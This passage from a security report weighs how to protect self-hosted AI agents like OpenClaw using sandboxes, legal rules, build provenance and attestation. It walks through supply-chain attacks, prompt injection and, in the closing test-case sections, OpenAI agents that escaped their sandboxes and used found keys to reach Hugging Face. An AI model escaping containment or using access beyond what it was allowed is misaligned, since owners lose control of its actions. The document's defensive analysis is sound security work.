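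Switching on every protection wouldn't be enough, because people also loosen settings that annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Hobbyists are likely to turn a sandbox off within a week if half their skills fail in it. A good default would be one they rarely notice, such as a separate workspace with a few common tools already installed.

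### Rules that impose isolation

Employers and governments can require isolation instead of leaving it to the owner. In March 2026, some workplaces in China received notices to keep OpenClaw off office machines and, in some cases, off phones connected to office networks. These rules separate the agent from office systems by location, so nobody has to configure a sandbox or judge whether a particular installation is safe. The rule on phones also covers a network path that a separate device leaves open.

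But staff lose the assistant at work even where it would be harmless. The notices also can't stop someone from bringing in a document that an assistant wrote at home. In the earlier example of an office with 100 guarded agents, banning the one unvetted agent did little to prevent a break-in somewhere, though it would keep that agent from spreading a compromise to the others.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts the duty on manufacturers. Companies that supply software commercially in the EU must ship it with secure default settings, based on their assessment of its risks, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a made-to-order product. Under the 2024 act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and must provide secure defaults from December 11, 2027.

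Most of these duties don't apply to open-source software if its makers don't supply it commercially. A non-profit can earn money and still qualify for this exemption if it spends everything left after costs on its non-profit aims. OpenClaw's foundation therefore probably has no legal duty to switch on the sandbox. It might count as an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but they don't face fines under the act. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home has no duties under it.

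The act could still affect products that companies build on OpenClaw. If Microsoft supplies Scout commercially in the EU after the December 2027 date, it will have to give Scout secure defaults, and it might contribute some of that work to the shared code. But the act doesn't require a sandbox, so a manufacturer could argue that prompts or an address list are enough. In principle, the act would also cover people who sell "unlocked" agents, though they are unlikely to comply.

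The exemption is reasonable, since volunteers who give away code shouldn't need a compliance department. But it means the fewest legal requirements apply to the software whose owners get the least help from others. Companies that fund OpenClaw, or marketplaces that list its skills, could make their support conditional on a safer default without any change in the law.

### An assistant that reaches everything

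The main objection to isolation is that an agent is useful because it can reach everything. An assistant in an empty virtual machine with no accounts is safe, but it has little use. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, argues that an agent's value "requires punching holes through every boundary".

How much a virtual machine helps depends on the task, as two examples in OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 show. In the first, the assistant watches for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. It needs only the school's emails and one person to write to, so it would work nearly as well in a virtual machine with forwarded mail. In the second, the owner's brother asks which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the assistant finds the receipt in the owner's email and replies. To do that, it needs permission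 to search old mail and send a message, and a virtual machine does little to limit the damage an assistant with both permissions can do.

For the second kind of task, the owner could let the assistant search a copy of old receipts but require it to ask before sending anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules based on consequences that people without a software background can recognise, such as spending money, sending a message, deleting something or opening private information. Prompts limited to these actions would probably be less frequent than prompts for every command, and they would be easier to judge. But the paper also cites a concern from other research that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. If a rule lets the assistant message family members, for example, an attacker could use that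 permission to ask a grandparent for money.

Some jobs can't be divided this way, because an assistant that tidies a whole hard drive has to read all of it. An owner who wants that should at least keep the assistant away from strangers' emails and unfamiliar skills, since an attacker needs some way to reach it. OpenClaw's advice to run separate copies is meant for people who don't trust one another, but a single owner could also run one assistant for private files and another for the internet. Running two takes more effort than most hobbyists will want to make.

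People can isolate an agent and still keep the main reason for running their own. TechSpot argues that many people now get most of what OpenClaw does from apps they already pay for, and that its remaining advantage is ownership of the hardware, the model and the data. People who run the agent in a virtual machine on their own computer keep all three.

### The four test cases

Isolation would have contained the hijacked Cline release only for developers who installed Cline itself inside a container or virtual machine, because the attacker's code ran during installation. The malware in the "unlocked" Claude Code would have found few passwords to steal in a clean virtual machine, though it could still have sent strangers' traffic through the victim's internet connection. A container without network access would have stopped most of ClawHavoc's malicious skills if the agent ran the installer,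 but not if the owner followed the instructions and pasted the command into a terminal outside the container. OpenAI's agents were already in sandboxes, but they escaped through the internal package service they were allowed to use and then reached Hugging Face.

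## Attestation as proof of what software is running

Attestation is a way to find out which program an agent is, whereas a sandbox limits the agent's reach whatever the program. An attestation is a statement about software, signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and that it hasn't been changed since. Provenance attestation covers where a program came from, and remote attestation covers what a machine has loaded.

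A valid signature can show who built the code or which code a machine is running, but not that the code is safe. It also doesn't cover the emails and web pages an agent reads later.

### From source code to package

GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares provenance to the record of a painting's past owners. A package's record leads back to the exact version of the source code and the steps that turned it into a package. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), a guide from an open-source security group, describes the process roughly as follows:

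1. A build service, such as GitHub Actions, builds the package from public source code on one of its own machines.
2. The service issues a signed token that names the source code and the build instructions.
3. The publishing tool creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the temporary key to that build.
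4. The tool signs a statement containing the build details and the package's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A copy goes into a public log. The tool then discards the private key, which leaves no lasting key for a thief to steal.
5. The registry checks the signature and the fingerprint, and stores the statement with the package.
6. An installer can repeat the checks before it installs anything.

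This helps because attackers can hide code in a finished package, where few people look. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so comparing the two could have exposed it. But Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have put everything in the source, in which case valid provenance would have pointed to source code that contained the backdoor. OpenSSF also does not try to verify the people behind a package or their intentions.

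In May 2026 attackers targeted TanStack, a family of packages for building websites, and published 84 malicious packages with valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance format npm uses, they proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran the attackers' code. It planted files in a cache that the release build later used. When that build ran, the planted code copied the build's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. TanStack's tests had caught a problem and both builds failed, but the packages were already public.

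SLSA grades build services by how well they resist tampering. npm's provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted service and an authenticated statement. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing keys. According to SLSA, a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from changing the cache they share with release builds, according to its blog post on disrupting supply-chain attacks.

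### Checking the hijacked Cline release

The stolen token let the attacker bypass Cline's source code and build service. npm added its usual registry signature to the malicious release, but this valid signature showed only that the file came from npm.

The missing provenance was easier to notice. Plate compared the release with the test version published just before it, which had provenance and listed GitHub Actions as its publisher, while the malicious version had no provenance and listed an ordinary account, clinebotorg. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity, which sells this kind of monitoring, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

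An installer that required provenance for every package would have blocked the release, but it would also block most other packages. In an example from the documentation of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, 74 of a project's 1,267 packages have attestations. A more practical rule is to block any release that has weaker evidence than earlier releases of the same package. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, offers this as an option.

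pnpm's rule would probably have stopped the Cline release, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. The rule compares a normal release only with earlier normal releases and ignores test versions. Likhith writes that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases came through the signed route, in which case pnpm would have refused the malicious one. But OSV notes that Cline's publishing "now uses" provenance, which could mean that before the attack only the test versions had it.

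npm's own installer would not have helped. According to Ledger, npm checks attestations only if the user runs a separate command after installation, by which time any installation scripts have already run. In this case, the script would have installed OpenClaw before the user could check anything.

Cline's maintainers revoked the token and now publish through GitHub Actions. It is unclear why they had kept the token route open. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) gives one common reason: until September a package could have only one signed publishing route, so some maintainers kept a token for test versions or other special cases. Cline publishes test versions, so its maintainers may have kept their token for the same reason.

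npm has also made stolen tokens less useful. The OpenJS Foundation notes that new tokens with publishing rights have lasted at most 90 days since February 2026, though this still gives a thief plenty of time. A stronger change should come around January 2027, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. Tokens that skip the second login check will then be able only to propose a release, which a person must approve. That would close the route the Cline attacker used.

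A change to npm would also have blocked this attack, without any signatures. GitHub (2026) announced in June that npm 12 would run packages' installation scripts only if the user allowed them, and the new version came out in July. With that default, the line added to Cline would only have produced a warning. However, an attacker could still put malicious code in Cline itself, which would run when the developer started the program.

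### How many packages have provenance, and who checks

Provenance is fairly common among popular npm packages that release often, but rare across whole registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a sample of packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest version of packages in four registries.

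| Packages | Share with provenance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Popular on npm, with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen on npm, with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| All packages in npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |

Solarin and colleagues also tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compare the results with the published files. This is a stronger test than checking a signature, because a clean rebuild would differ from a package poisoned during the original build. On npm, they could confirm about 27% of packages without provenance and 53% of those with it. But most of that gap remained when they ignored the provenance and located the source code by other means, and the signed record added only 1.5 percentage points. The gap seems to exist mostly because projects that publish provenance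 already have more orderly builds.

Few installers check for provenance. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule. Private projects would raise the total, but npm users and their build systems download one popular package, semver, about a billion times a week.

Santos-Grueiro also applied pnpm's rule to 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials, not including the Cline attack. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all in the five attacks where the package already had provenance or similar evidence. In the other seven, the rule had no earlier evidence to compare against. Attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check by adding their own evidence, because pnpm checks what kind of evidence a release has, not whether it points to the right project. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept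 out 36 of the 41. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, the default wait is one day, which is longer than the bad Cline release was up.

The rule also blocks legitimate updates, including the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One security fix, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these 16 failures because a maintainer had published it by hand. People tend to switch off checks that often block harmless things, as they do with permission prompts, and many users respond to these failures by making exceptions. In 290 repositories, the exceptions cover whole packages, so they would also let in a malicious release of the same package.

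### What a chip can vouch for

Provenance ends when the package reaches the user's computer. Remote attestation starts there. Most recent PCs have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, which can keep a record of what the machine has loaded:

1. As the computer starts, each piece of software takes the hash of the next one before running it.
2. The chip combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the software), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by". No program can write a chosen value into the register, so software that loads later can't erase the evidence of what loaded earlier.
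3. A distant service sends the computer a random number.
4. The chip signs the register values together with that number, using a key that the service can trace to a genuine chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
5. The service checks the signature and compares the values with a list it accepts. If they match, it grants access.

A successful attestation shows that a machine with a genuine chip loaded software from the accepted list. That software may still have flaws, and the machine's owner may be able to fake the attestation. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from a modern Intel server processor using equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which hobbyists have when they run agents on their own hardware.

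This scheme is hard to apply to agents. On an ordinary PC the record usually ends with the operating system, which would have to measure each program as well. OpenClaw consists of scripts run by another program, Node, so measuring Node alone wouldn't identify the agent. The list of accepted values would also need a new entry about every two days at the pace of OpenClaw's releases before version 2.0, and an owner who changed the code would have a value of their own.

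Even perfect measurements of the code would miss most prompt injection. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* didn't need to change OpenClaw's code, so a service that checked only the code would have accepted both infected and clean assistants. The service could also check a hash of the assistant's memory, but the memory changes daily, so nobody could list the acceptable values in advance.

Remote attestation works better for a company's servers, which run a few approved versions of their software on similar machines. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, an iPhone sends certain AI requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. This protects customers by letting them check the company, but it doesn't restrict what they run at home.

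The family computer could use a local version of attestation. On a Mac, the system keychain can tie a saved password to the signed program that stored it, and prompt the owner before another program reads it. Storing a coding agent's key this way makes it harder for the assistant to take than keeping it in a text file. But an assistant that can run commands might start the coding agent and use the key through it. Malware such as Atomic Stealer also tricks owners into typing the password that unlocks the keychain.

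### Signatures for agents and their tools

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose a demonstration project and ask whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware or software. The standards they list include SPIFFE and its companion program SPIRE, which checks facts about a running program, such as which account started it, before issuing it an identity.

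This makes sense in a company, where administrators control both the machines and the program that does the checking. At home the owner controls both, so a bank would have to trust what the owner reports. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though they may cover individuals' agents later. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. This tracking would protect better against prompt injection than proving the agent's identity, because the agent being manipulated is usually the genuine one.

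An agent's tools and skills can have signatures too. A signed release lets the harness confirm that an update comes from the same publisher and that nobody changed it on the way. But the signature doesn't cover what the tool downloads later, such as the product list that the fake financial adviser on ClawHub fetched. Requiring a signature on that list would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the skill.

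Who can require signed tools depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations share, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can require signatures throughout its own system, and partners can agree on a common list of publishers. On the open internet, each service has to decide which signatures to accept. An office that lets staff connect their own assistants to its Slack account is in between, because it controls the account but not the assistants.

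Signed web requests are a lighter option when agents deal with strangers. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key on a website, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers an expiry time and the name of the site the agent is visiting, so a thief can't reuse it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in a similar way.

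A hobbyist could also publish a key without asking a government or a vendor. A shop could then recognise the same agent on its next visit and block it if it had misbehaved. But the signature proves only that the signer has the key, not what software is running. If the key is in a text file on the family computer, anyone who hijacks the agent can sign as its owner.

### When an altered system fails the check

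The main objection to remote attestation is that it can exclude people for changing their own software. Google met this objection in 2023, when some of its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the visitor's browser for a signed statement about the device and its software, supplied by a third party such as the maker of the operating system, and would then decide whether to trust the visitor. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games.

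Mozilla and several smaller browser makers opposed the plan. Critics feared that sites would admit only a few approved browsers and systems, and that people who used Linux or blocked ads would lose access to much of the web. The engineers had considered withholding the statement from a small random share of visitors so that no site could depend on it, but this would also have made the check less useful against bots. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower one for media embedded in Android apps.

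Android phones already have a similar check. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a genuine, certified device, and some banking apps won't work if it isn't. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, fails the usual check because Google hasn't certified it. Yet a certified phone that has had no security updates for years can pass. In 2025, Google began requiring an update within the past year for the strictest grade on newer versions of Android, but apps can accept a weaker grade.

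The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose a bank accepts only official releases of OpenClaw. If a hobbyist made their copy safer by removing the code that runs commands, the program's hash would change and the bank would refuse it. The bank would still accept an official release whose user had left the sandbox off and automatically approved every action.

The bank also has reason to refuse unattested agents, because it can't tell a careful change from one made by malware, and each fraud it prevents may be worth more than the few customers it turns away. But refusal hurts those customers, particularly if every bank follows the same list. A better rule would let unattested agents do low-risk things, such as reading a balance, and have the owner approve payments on another device. The bank could apply the same rule to attested agents, since attackers can hijack those too.

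### Could hobbyists sign their own builds?

Hobbyists could sign their own builds, and in some cases should. Someone who maintains a modified OpenClaw can put the source on GitHub, have GitHub's service build it, and get provenance like any other project. Friends who install it could then check that each update comes from the same source. If a thief stole the maintainer's publishing token, they might notice that the next release had no provenance. This would protect small projects from the kind of attack that hit Cline.

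A hobbyist who builds on a home computer can't offer the same proof. OpenSSF says that trustworthy provenance needs a build service that the person running the build can't tamper with. For this reason, it advises registries not to require provenance from everyone, and sees provenance as something projects add as they grow. Publishing provenance also reduces privacy, because the public log records where the source code is, and most people who run a private assistant would have no reason to accept this.

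The larger problem is that anyone can sign. The account that offered the fake "unlocked" Claude Code could have built its malware on GitHub and obtained valid provenance that correctly identified the fake repository as the source. Checking provenance helps only if the installer knows which source to expect. That is easy for a well-known program, but a stranger wouldn't know what source to expect for a hobbyist's own version. A self-signed build can show people who already trust the hobbyist that it comes from the same person as earlier builds, but it gives a bank or a vendor little reason to begin trusting that person.

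Wider use of provenance for packages and skills is worthwhile, because build services handle most of the process and honest hobbyists can take part. It should be combined with a short delay on new releases, which did better in Santos-Grueiro's comparison. Requiring remote attestation from agents that people run at home is much harder to justify, since it would reject agents with harmless changes and accept an official copy that an attacker had just hijacked.

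### The four test cases

An installer with pnpm's optional rule would probably have refused the hijacked Cline release, but npm would have installed it and checked the provenance later, if at all. The "unlocked" Claude Code was a direct download with no installer to check it, and people looking for an unofficial copy wouldn't have expected Anthropic's signature. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed their own skills, and the harmful program usually came from somewhere else. Signatures would therefore have helped only if the computer refused to run programs from unknown developers. OpenAI's agents would have passed a check on their software, because it was the software OpenAI had started. However, some of the keys they found would have been useless if Hugging Face had tied them to particular machines.
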